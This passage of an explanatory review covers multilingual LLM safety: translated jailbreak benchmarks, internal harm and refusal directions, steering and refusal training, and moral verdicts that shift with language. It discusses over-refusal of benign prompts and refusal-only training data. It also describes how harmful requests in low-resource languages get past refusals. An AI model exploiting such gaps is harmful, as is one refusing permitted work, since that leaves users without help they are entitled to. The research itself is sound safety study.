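However, a single request about stealing a car accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries, with gaps between 2.4 and 8.6. The other ten average about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The evidence on weapons is stronger, because the two largest gaps come from different requests and the remaining 14 entries still average 2.4. Machine judges also disagreed more often about responses to the 100 combinations than about the rest (18% against 10%), so some of the largest gaps may partly reflect grading errors.

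### Bad translations, harmless prompts and unfamiliar ideas

The Bengali version of the request about stealing a car was seriously mistranslated and asked how to warm a car up. Only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe. Another request used the Bengali word for medicine instead of illegal drugs, so it sounded like a question about running a pharmacy. Mistranslated prompts like these can lead a test to report a safety failure in a language when the fault is in the test.

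Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, although the MultiJail paper had described the translations as native. Severe errors were also more common among the largest gaps, appearing in six of the top 50, when about two would be expected by chance.

Yet across all the prompts, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variance in τ. Automatic quality scores correlated with τ at about −0.10, which gives the 1% when squared, and native speakers' ratings at only −0.01. Severe translation errors can still cause some of the largest gaps without much affecting these correlations, because they are rare. Correcting the translations would remove some false alarms but leave most of the gaps unexplained.

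The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with the native speakers' ratings, with an average correlation of 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese, and unreliable measurements tend to make real relationships look weaker than they are. Native speakers also did not rate the translations into Swahili and Javanese, the languages in which the most prompts were harder than in English.

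Some of the supposedly harmful prompts were not harmful even in English. A model rated the English wording of 45 of the 315 prompts (14%) as mostly or entirely benign. One prompt asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing would be a false refusal, but the study would count it as a safe response. These prompts don't explain the differences between languages, because the gaps on them were not unusually large, but they do give overcautious models an unfair advantage.

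Even a well-translated prompt can lose its force. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned US Social Security numbers or the FBI, and in five cases the tone or the apparent threat had changed. But the speakers did not examine prompts with small gaps for comparison, and those might contain just as many American references. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat cultural mismatch as only a plausible cause.

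### How far the English reversal goes

The reversal refutes the idea that every model is safest in English and becomes less safe as a language's resources shrink. It does not show that models are generally safer in low-resource languages. Of the 61 configurations, 39 were less safe in at least one other language than in English.

One objection is that people wrote the prompts in English, and translation may lose some of the wording that makes a request clear and urgent. The model would then look safer in other languages because it received milder requests.

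Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar, translated wording should make models less safe outside English, which is the opposite of the reversal. But translation may also have made the requests milder, which could well make a model safer. Their better argument is that all the models received the same prompts but only some showed the reversal, whereas milder prompts would be expected to affect every model. Even so, some models may be more sensitive than others to how a request is worded. The reversal also appeared with another set of prompts, XSafety, so it is less likely to be a quirk of MultiJail. However, XSafety was translated from English too, so translation could still explain the reversal.

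A fairer test would use requests written by native speakers of each language and matched for seriousness. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) comes closer to this by using 25 categories of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, platforms and laws. But the more closely a request fits one country, the harder it is to find an equally serious one for another.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tried a compromise that kept the basic request but replaced a generic group, institution or event with a local one. Most models gave fewer harmful answers to the local versions than to the ordinary translations. When the rest of the wording was identical, the two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version did so in both. A translated test may therefore estimate the overall rate of harmful answers reasonably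 well and still miss particular local dangers.

Another objection is that Zhang and colleagues left out open models, but the same study found the reversal in two such models. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to 8.0% of requests in English and an average of 5.3% across 59 other languages. For Google's Gemma 4, the rates were 6.0% and 4.2%.

The averages hide differences between languages, though. Llama did worse than in English in 15 of the 59 languages, including Yoruba (16.0%), Bengali (14.0%) and Japanese (14.5%), a high-resource language. Gemma's result depended on which requests were used. On a different set, it gave harmful answers to 0.8% of requests in English and 3.2% in translation.

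The pattern can also vary between versions of a model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring responses from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and across all four languages. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 overall, which implies about 0.53 in the other three languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English but only about 0.49 in the others. None of the languages is low-resource, and a difference as small as DeepSeek's could be due to chance. But Grok's equal scores suggest that the large reversal in its earlier versions may not be a lasting feature of the model.

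Zhang and colleagues could not explain why some models do worse in English. They suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety. Testing this would require examining the models' internals, but their data contain only responses.

Their formula can predict some results in a language that was left out of its data. They measured its accuracy by how often it gave a safe response a higher predicted chance of being safe than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they withheld a random fifth of the responses, the formula scored 0.94, or 0.89 without τ. When they withheld an entire language, it scored 0.875 with or without τ, because the prompt gaps that τ represents can't be estimated without data from that language. A developer could use the formula to estimate which models and requests are risky in general, but would still have to test in Hausa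 to find out which requests are unusually risky there.

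## Recognising harm and acting on it

When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, it may have failed to recognise that the request was harmful, perhaps because it mistook a question about poisoning a neighbour for one about poisoning rats, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The response looks the same in both cases, but a model that misses the harm needs to learn more Swahili, while one that recognises it may only need to be adjusted to refuse more readily.

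Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to tell these failures apart, so they can only study open models. Most of the evidence comes from small models that are about two years old.

### A score for harmfulness

As a model reads a request, it represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Aziz and colleagues looked in these lists for signs that a request was harmful, across 23 languages. They used the list at the end of the request, after the model has read everything but before it begins to answer.

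They averaged the lists for harmful requests (μ_H) and the lists for harmless ones (μ_N). The difference between the two averages is a direction that points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one. They scaled it to a length of 1:

*v* = (μ_H − μ_N) / |μ_H − μ_N|

Any new request, with list *h*, then gets a harmfulness score by projection onto this direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results:

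*s* = *h* · *v*

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, so the harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A new request at (3, 4) scores 5.0, which is closer to the harmful average.

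Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it unchanged to the rest. If it still separated harmful from harmless requests in Khmer, the model would have to represent the difference there in a way partly similar to how it does in those ten languages.

The requests came from an enlarged version of PolyRefuse, a test set that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Google Translate produced all the non-English versions. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

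| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, compared with about 1% in the high-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for much of the difference. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in that language depended little on whether a request was harmful.

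A machine judge labelled the responses and probably made those in low-resource languages look slightly safer than they were. In a sample of 600 responses in those languages, the judge counted 146 refusals, while people counted 127.

Harmful requests tended to score higher than harmless ones in every language, including some in which the model rarely refused. Aziz and colleagues measured this using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them. If the models had failed to notice harm in the low-resource languages, harmful and harmless requests in those languages would have had similar scores.

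### A threshold set for English

The scores still separated the requests, but harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower than the same requests in high-resource ones. If a model refused any request that scored above 5.5, for example, it could refuse a harmful request in a high-resource language but not the same request in a low-resource one.

| | Scores in English | Scores in another language |
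|---|---|---|
| Four harmful requests | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Four harmless requests | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1, 2 |

In English, the model refuses all four harmful requests and answers all four harmless ones. In the second language, every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1 in both languages. But only one harmful request reaches the refusal threshold of 5.5, so the model answers the other three. A threshold of 2.5 would produce no errors in the second language but two false refusals in English. Real models have no sharp cut-off, but they become more likely to refuse as the score rises.

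A score could also track harm without affecting what the model does, as a thermometer tracks a fever without causing it. Aziz and colleagues therefore strengthened the signal by adding a multiple of the direction, λ*v*, to the model's internal list. Because *v* has a length of 1, this raises the score by exactly λ:

(*h* + λ*v*) · *v* = *s* + λ

In the invented example, adding 3 would raise the scores of harmful requests in the second language to between 6 and 9, as in English, and leave the scores of harmless ones below the threshold. In the real models, strengthening the signal restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and these languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones. Both results are consistent with the signal being present but too weak. However, the models still answered some harmful requests after the signal was strengthened, so a low score can't be the whole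 explanation.

### Harm or just wording?

A high AUC shows that a score separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could do so by topic or style rather than by harm. PolyRefuse's harmful requests are for things like defamatory articles, while its harmless ones are everyday tasks from a general collection.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with a simple classifier that they trained on a model's internal activity in English and then applied to nine other languages. One test used ordinary harmless tasks, much like those in PolyRefuse. The other used XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar words, such as the earlier example of killing a frozen computer program. Even the length of a request gave an AUC of 0.69 in the easy test, but only 0.53 in the hard one. These are the classifier's results for Qwen2.5-7B:

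| Language | AUC, easy test | AUC, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya Expanse, another multilingual model, gave similar results. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing when the wording gave no clues, so an easy test with such clues can make a weak signal look intact.

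The paper describes both halves of XSTest as safe. This looks like a mistake, because XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, and the classifier separated them almost perfectly in English.

Poor translation is a more serious worry. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and checked how closely the letters matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by 0.04 or less in the other two. This suggests that translation errors don't explain Telugu's larger drop. But the check could miss errors that change whether a request is harmful, because in many XSTest requests that depends on a single word. If a translator turned "kill a process" into "kill a person", most of the letters would still match.

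Another possible cause is the way models split text. Qwen breaks Telugu into about eight fragments for every English word and Amharic into about five, which may spread the meaning of a request across too many pieces. However, Hindi also needs about five, and its AUC fell by only 0.07. The study covered nine languages, too few to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training text.

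The choice of layer may also matter. Balani and Panda read Qwen's activity at layer 23 of 28 in the hard test because that layer worked best in English, but it may not be the best one for other languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of six languages a request was in from the activity of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. It was right 99.6% of the time in an early layer, 40% in a middle layer and 96% in the last. If Qwen works similarly, a classifier trained on English in a late layer would carry over poorly to other languages, even if the middle layers held a shared signal.

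Kompella and Mahajan also give the best evidence that a model can register harm without acting on it. They paired each of 100 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one, so the two were harder to tell apart by topic. In the middle of the model, the direction from harmless to harmful was nearly the same in English as in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The difference between harmful and harmless requests was only about two-thirds as large in the Indian languages as in English, which resembles the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

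However, this direction was almost unrelated to the change in the last layers that produced a refusal. Sarvam-30B sends each word fragment through a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks. The sub-networks most associated with harm in English overlapped substantially with those in the Indian languages in the middle layers (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all in the last layer (0.03). The model may therefore recognise harm in a similar way in all six languages but depend on different sub-networks in each to turn this into a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan present this as a possible explanation for the failures, since they did not test whether the lack of overlap causes them.

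When Sarvam-30B's internal harm signal was strengthened at every step of writing the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. The effect of strengthening the signal just once faded within about two layers.

These results apply to languages that Sarvam's developers chose to train on, so they don't show that this or any other model would recognise harm equally well in Amharic.

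### Is the refusal direction universal?

Wang and colleagues claimed in 2025 that models use the same "refusal direction" in every language in which they refuse reliably. They tested 14 languages and found that directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai were nearly parallel and that changing any of them affected refusals in all the other languages. In Gemma, strengthening the English direction reduced harmful answers to zero in most languages.

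The exception was Yoruba, in which the same push reduced Gemma's harmful answers from 58% to 28%. Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study, so the results could not show whether it was typical of such languages.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (closely related to Persian). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

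| Language | Unmodified model | With the English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92 | 43 |

The English direction halved the harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik. This is similar to the result for Yoruba, so the effect is not unique to Yoruba.

Ivanova also extracted directions from the other languages. The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one in most cases. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions have no reliable effect in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik. In Ivanova's figures, changing the Tajik direction shifted the refusal rate by 47 percentage points in Belarusian and 28 in English. Changing the Bashkir direction shifted it by 19 points in Belarusian and 1 point in English.

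The weak results for Bashkir may also come partly from the method. Ivanova tested every direction in layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one in layers 35–40, and the Tajik one in layers 20–25. Wang and colleagues' procedure also computes a direction only from harmful requests that the model is inclined to refuse. In a language where the model refuses one harmful request in ten, this leaves few examples, and the direction could be mostly noise.

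The strongest challenge to a shared representation of harm comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also wrote versions that suited local culture. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average internal list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, giving a difference *r*. They then asked how much of the English difference survived:

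retained signal = 100 × (*r*_English · *r*_other) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

The result is 100% if the two differences are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. These are the figures for the directly translated questions:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
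| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

Almost nothing survived except Swahili in Llama. The localised versions gave similar figures, so the result doesn't depend on whether the question sounds foreign. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no language-independent representation of harm.

### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. AUC depends on whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while the retained signal depends on how much higher. Suppose harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 0 in English, but 1 and 0 in Twi. The retained signal in Twi is then 10%, but the AUC could still be close to 1 if the Twi scores vary little around their averages. Small positive values for the retained signal, like those for Twi, are therefore compatible with what Aziz and colleagues found.

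The negative figures are harder to reconcile. They mean that harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 in Amharic and Swahili for models from the same Llama and Qwen families, so the two studies do disagree about whether the signal is present in those languages.

Differences in method might explain this:

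- **Source of the direction.** Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which should average out whatever is peculiar to any one of them. Oppong and colleagues used English alone.
- **Layer.** Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most affected refusals, which was layer 10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen. Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16 in every model.
- **Prompts.** PolyRefuse contrasts blunt harmful instructions with everyday tasks, so its AUCs may be too high for the reason that Balani and Panda give. Oppong and colleagues used questions from a different test set, with better translations.

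No study has varied these one at a time. The most informative next step would be to apply both measures to the same models, at every layer, with closely matched harmful and harmless requests written by native speakers.

The studies agree on what goes wrong more than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think that models understand harmful requests in these languages but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is that the model's internal representations of translated and localised questions differed from those of harmless prompts in very similar ways, with cosmatching similarities above 0.95. But using the same harmless prompts for both comparisons makes the differences look more alike, and the two versions can also look similar because they share a topic, even if the model recognises neither as harmful. Mistral's fluent Swahili answer to a harmful request is better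 evidence of understanding, though it is a single example.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. This partly describes the same thing as the lower scores, since harmful requests that score lower are also closer to harmless ones. But their measure of separation doesn't match the models' behaviour. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. By this measure, the model separated requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

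The evidence suggests that models detect harm in languages they have learned well but often fail to act on it. In languages with very little text, such as Amharic and Bashkir, the model's signal of harm may itself be weak, and it is unclear how much of that signal reflects harm rather than wording.

### Repair with 32 examples

If the signal is present but too low, a developer may be able to correct the threshold without retraining the model. In the invented example, one harmful request that scores 4 and one harmless request that scores 1 would be enough to suggest a threshold of 2.5. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often helped. Correcting the threshold this way worked better than using the same examples to compute a new direction for the language, because it requires estimating only one number instead of thousands.

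Their full repair adds a small classifier that reads the model's activity and decides whether a request is harmful. If so, it strengthens the harm signal, and otherwise it weakens the signal to avoid a false refusal. They built the classifier from high-resource languages and then tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Across the six low-resource languages and three models, the average results were:

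| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9 | 9.9 |
| Classifier from high-resource languages only | 54.5 | 10.1 |
| With 32 examples of each kind added | 67.2 | 12.7 |

The examples mattered most for Llama. Without the repair, its refusal rate was 26.6 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The untuned classifier reduced this difference to 19.0 points, making the model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, while tuning with the 64 local examples raised it to 41.5 points. A developer who skipped the local examples could therefore make the model worse while believing they had repaired it.

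The repair barely changed scores on a general knowledge test and increased the models' response time by about 2% or less. It also raised refusal rates for harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages, from 15% to 89% for Gemma and from 6% to 68% for Qwen. Many of these requests were about local religion and politics.

Even so, the models answered about a third of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of these cases, so a better classifier might fix most of them. In Qwen, the classifier had detected the harm in 68% of them, but strengthening the signal did not produce a refusal. The worst case was Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests to Qwen but the model refused only 32%, a gap that adjusting a threshold can't close.

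The figures probably understate how often the repaired models would refuse harmless requests in everyday use. PolyRefuse's harmless requests rarely sound dangerous, so they barely test how the models would treat a Sinhala speaker who asks how to kill weeds. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so the developer and anyone who runs an open model can use it, but a government with access only to a commercial chatbot can't.

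### Training refusals in more languages

The alternative is more safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues divide repairs into those that improve the training data, those that change what the training rewards, and those that alter a model's internals directly, as recalibration does. Their review suggests that the quality of the data can matter more than the quantity. In one Hindi project, 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The review also cites evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its existing safeguards even when all the new text is harmless.

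*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares training in different sets of languages. It introduces RefusEU, a dataset of more than 4,000 harmful questions in each of 12 European languages. Each question comes with a refusal and a response that complies. The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the other response.

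The researchers began with public versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that no longer refused harmful requests. This let them measure the effect of the new training without interference from the old safeguards. They tested each model on 1,400 new questions per language. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers for all 12 languages and for the six with fewer resources: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

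| Training languages | Examples | 8B, all 12 | 8B, six with fewer resources | 70B, all 12 | 70B, six with fewer resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All 12, balanced | 34,668 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

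Training in English alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Balanced training cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English is not enough. In their figures, the balanced set gave the lowest rates only in the larger model, although they write that it did so in both. In the smaller model, English-only training did better than balanced training, and training without English did best.

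The balanced set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. The extra examples alone could explain some of the balanced set's success in the larger model. A fairer test would spread 2,889 examples over all 12 languages, or about 240 in each.

A further set of experiments avoids this problem by training the smaller model on one language at a time. After training in English, an average of 2.5% of answers across the 12 languages were harmful, compared with 3.5% after training in French and 21% after training in Latvian. The model trained in Latvian gave harmful answers 35% of the time in English. So refusals carried over well from English to Latvian but badly from Latvian to English. Ivanova found a similar imbalance between English and Bashkir. Both imbalances probably arise because the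 model knows the smaller language less well.

These experiments may overstate how well refusals carry over from English. The original Llama models had learned to refuse before someone removed that behaviour, and the new training may have revived parts of it. The test questions also came from the same automatic process as the training questions. Finally, the "fewer resources" group has plenty of resources by world standards. Aziz and colleagues count Polish as a high-resource language, so the results may not hold for Hausa or Khmer.

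### What the extra refusals cost

A refusal is less useful if the user can't read it. After English-only training, the smaller model replied in the language of the question about two-thirds of the time, and for Slovak questions only 23% of the time. Balanced training did no better on average, and made the model answer most French questions in another language. The larger model nearly always used the right language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which Krasnodębska and colleagues tested for comparison, gave harmful answers to under 2% of questions in every language, but it usually refused with the same short sentence in English.

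On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 11 languages, no training set lowered either model's average score by more than about 0.3 points out of 100.

Written answers got worse after training. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 short tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and a machine judge rated how well each response completed the task from 1 to 5. In the six languages with fewer resources, the larger model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after balanced training and to 3.48 after English-only training. The version with balanced training was the safest but also the least useful on these tasks. The ratings are only a rough guide, because the test was small and some columns in the published tables repeat the same numbers for fluency and correctness, which may be a copying error.

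Some of the lost quality could be due to false refusals, which the study did not measure. This is a serious omission because every question in RefusEU is meant to be harmful and every preferred response is a refusal, so a model could succeed by refusing everything. The multiple-choice results don't rule out false refusals, since a model can pick the right option and still refuse a request to write something.

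*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested whether safety training made a model overcautious. The training targeted the internal pathways that several languages share for safety, and refusals were then measured on XSTest and on ordinary tasks in several languages. Refusal rates stayed low and close to those of the original model. Safety training across languages therefore need not make a model overcautious, but the RefusEU models were trained with a different method and may still be overcautious.

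## Moral and political answers that change with the language

Value-laden questions, such as whether to move an ageing parent into a care home or whether a country should raise its minimum wage, have no single correct answer. A value shift is a change in the judgement or priorities a model expresses when only the language of the question changes.

### Telling a value shift from noise

Models' output is usually partly random, so two answers can differ even if language has no effect. Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability *p* in English and *q* in Hindi. If it answers once in each language, the chance that the two answers disagree is:

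*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If the model answers yes with probability 0.9 in both languages, its answers in the two languages will differ 18% of the time. The value shift, which is the difference between the two probabilities *p* and *q*, is still zero. Researchers can estimate this shift by asking the question many times in each language.

Researchers can also turn the randomness off, but the model's answers may still depend on wording. They might favour "raising the minimum wage" but oppose "making employers pay more", for example. Translating a question also changes its wording, so some answers would change even if language itself made no difference. As with refusals, researchers can reword the English questions to see how many answers change because of wording alone.

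Refusals can also look like a shift in values. Suppose a model answers yes to five questions and no to five others in English. In Hindi, it answers yes to the same five but refuses to answer the rest. Among the questions it answers, the share of yes answers is 50% in English and 100% in Hindi, although no answer has changed from no to yes.

### Moral judgements in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, examined whether models adopt the moral views of a language's speakers. A 2026 revision covers 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged, for example, whether breaking a rule was acceptable or whether an excuse was reasonable. The researchers translated three of the four sets of questions, two from English and one from Chinese, into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because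 it has scenarios and human judgements from speakers of each language.

On the questions that came from English, the models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish 18% of the time, from those in Russian 20% and from those in Chinese 21%. This is the study's most direct evidence of value shifts, but 18% is also the rate in the earlier example, where there was no shift. The researchers compared languages only with one another, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed if they had just reworded the English questions.

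The main result is how closely the models' verdicts match those of people. On UniMoral, this score (a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. English scored highest even though the verdicts in each language were compared with those of its own speakers.

This score measures how often a model's answers match those of each language's speakers, so a gap between languages does not show that the model's values shifted. Suppose English and Hindi speakers disagree about 30 of 100 dilemmas. A model that gave the English speakers' answers in both languages would match English speakers on all 100 dilemmas and Hindi speakers on 70. A model that gave each group's answers in that group's language would change 30 answers and show no gap.

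The Hindi score is also low enough to suggest that the models often failed at the task. If each of two options is right half the time, guessing scores about 0.5, and always choosing the same option scores about 0.33. Some replies contained no usable answer. Larger Qwen models did much better than smaller ones in Hindi and Arabic, which is consistent with a lack of skill in the smaller models, but larger Gemma models did not improve in the same way.

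One published example shows how a mistake can look like a moral disagreement. In it, someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model called this excuse reasonable in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and gave no usable answer in Hindi. In Arabic it called the excuse unreasonable, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively. That is a reason to stop, so the Arabic answer looks more like a reasoning error than a different moral view.

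Farid and colleagues sort the inconsistencies into five overlapping kinds:

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework misfits | The ethical theory behind the reasoning | Consequences matter most in five languages, duty in Hindi |
| Asymmetric judgements | The verdict | The model accepts the trainer excuse in English but not in Arabic |
| Uneven reasoning | The steps that an explanation stresses | Arabic explanations more often discuss the people affected |
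| Loss of moral signals | The amount of moral vocabulary | Moral words fade towards the end of Russian explanations |
| Tilted values | The values that go with approval | Words about care go with approval in English but not in Spanish |

Asymmetric judgements are changes in the verdict, while framework misfits and tilted values concern priorities. Uneven reasoning and lost moral vocabulary are differences in how a model explains itself, and could arise even if its values stayed the same. The evidence on ethical theories comes from one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and some prompts specified which theory to apply. This makes the overall mix of theories hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why Hindi differed, since the tests were the same in every language.

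If the shifts were adaptations, they should follow the values of each language's speakers. Some do, such as the emphasis on duty in Hindi, which fits earlier research on South Asian moral norms. For a more direct test, the researchers compared the models' choices on UniMoral with the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. Psychologists often describe concern for care as widely shared, but how much those people valued care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, how much they valued fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity did not significantly predict the choices either.

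The test used only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could easily miss a modest link. Still, it gives no reason to think a model's answers in Hindi represent the views of Hindi speakers.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

A model given a dilemma in Chinese will often reason in Chinese, so if its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, the cause could be the language of either the question or the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated these two effects. They gave nine models 847 personal dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, and asked whether the writer had acted wrongly. They presented each dilemma in both English and Chinese, and told the models to reason about each version once in each language, which made four combinations.

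The table shows how often GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, blamed the writer in the dilemmas from the Chinese test.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40.4% | 32.5% |
| Story in Chinese | 37.8% | 31.4% |

An ordinary test would compare only the all-English and all-Chinese results, which differ by 9.0 percentage points. The two mixed-language conditions separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the story language. Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 7.9 points for English stories and 6.4 for Chinese ones, an average of 7.15. Switching the story from English to Chinese lowers it by 2.6 points when the reasoning is in English and 1.1 when it is in Chinese, an average of 1.85. Most of GLM's extra leniency in Chinese therefore comes from the language it reasons in.

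Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the rate of blame by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 3.5 for changing the story language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. However, three models often did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. In the six that followed it more than 90% of the time, the two effects were closer, at 5.2 and 3.5 points.

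For GLM, changing the story language reversed more individual verdicts than changing the reasoning language did (11.8% against 8.7%), but it changed the overall rate of blame less. This is because the reversals partly cancelled out, with roughly 7% of verdicts moving towards leniency and 5% towards blame. When the reasoning language changed, nearly all the reversals went towards leniency.

This also happens in models other than GLM. On the Chinese dilemmas, the nine models reversed an average of 16.1% of verdicts when the story language changed and 13.1% when the reasoning language changed. On the Reddit dilemmas, the averages were 18.3% and 17.8%. The reasoning language has more effect on how severely a model judges overall, but the story language has at least as much effect on whom it blames.

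Some of the reversals probably come from the wording of the translations. When Li and colleagues replaced their AI translations of the Reddit stories with Google's, the average difference between the all-English and all-Chinese results fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, although this drop could be due to chance. The reasoning language still had about twice the effect of the story language on the rate of blame.

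The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality. The order of these considerations by weight changed little between the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). The models mostly became more lenient without changing their priorities.

Individual explanations can still differ sharply. In one Reddit story, a couple who had lost their home were staying with relatives, who asked them to stop showering together. In English, a model blamed the hosts for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it sided with the hosts, on the grounds that householders may set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. The researchers picked this case because the verdict differed between the two languages, so it is weak evidence of how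 common such contrasts are.

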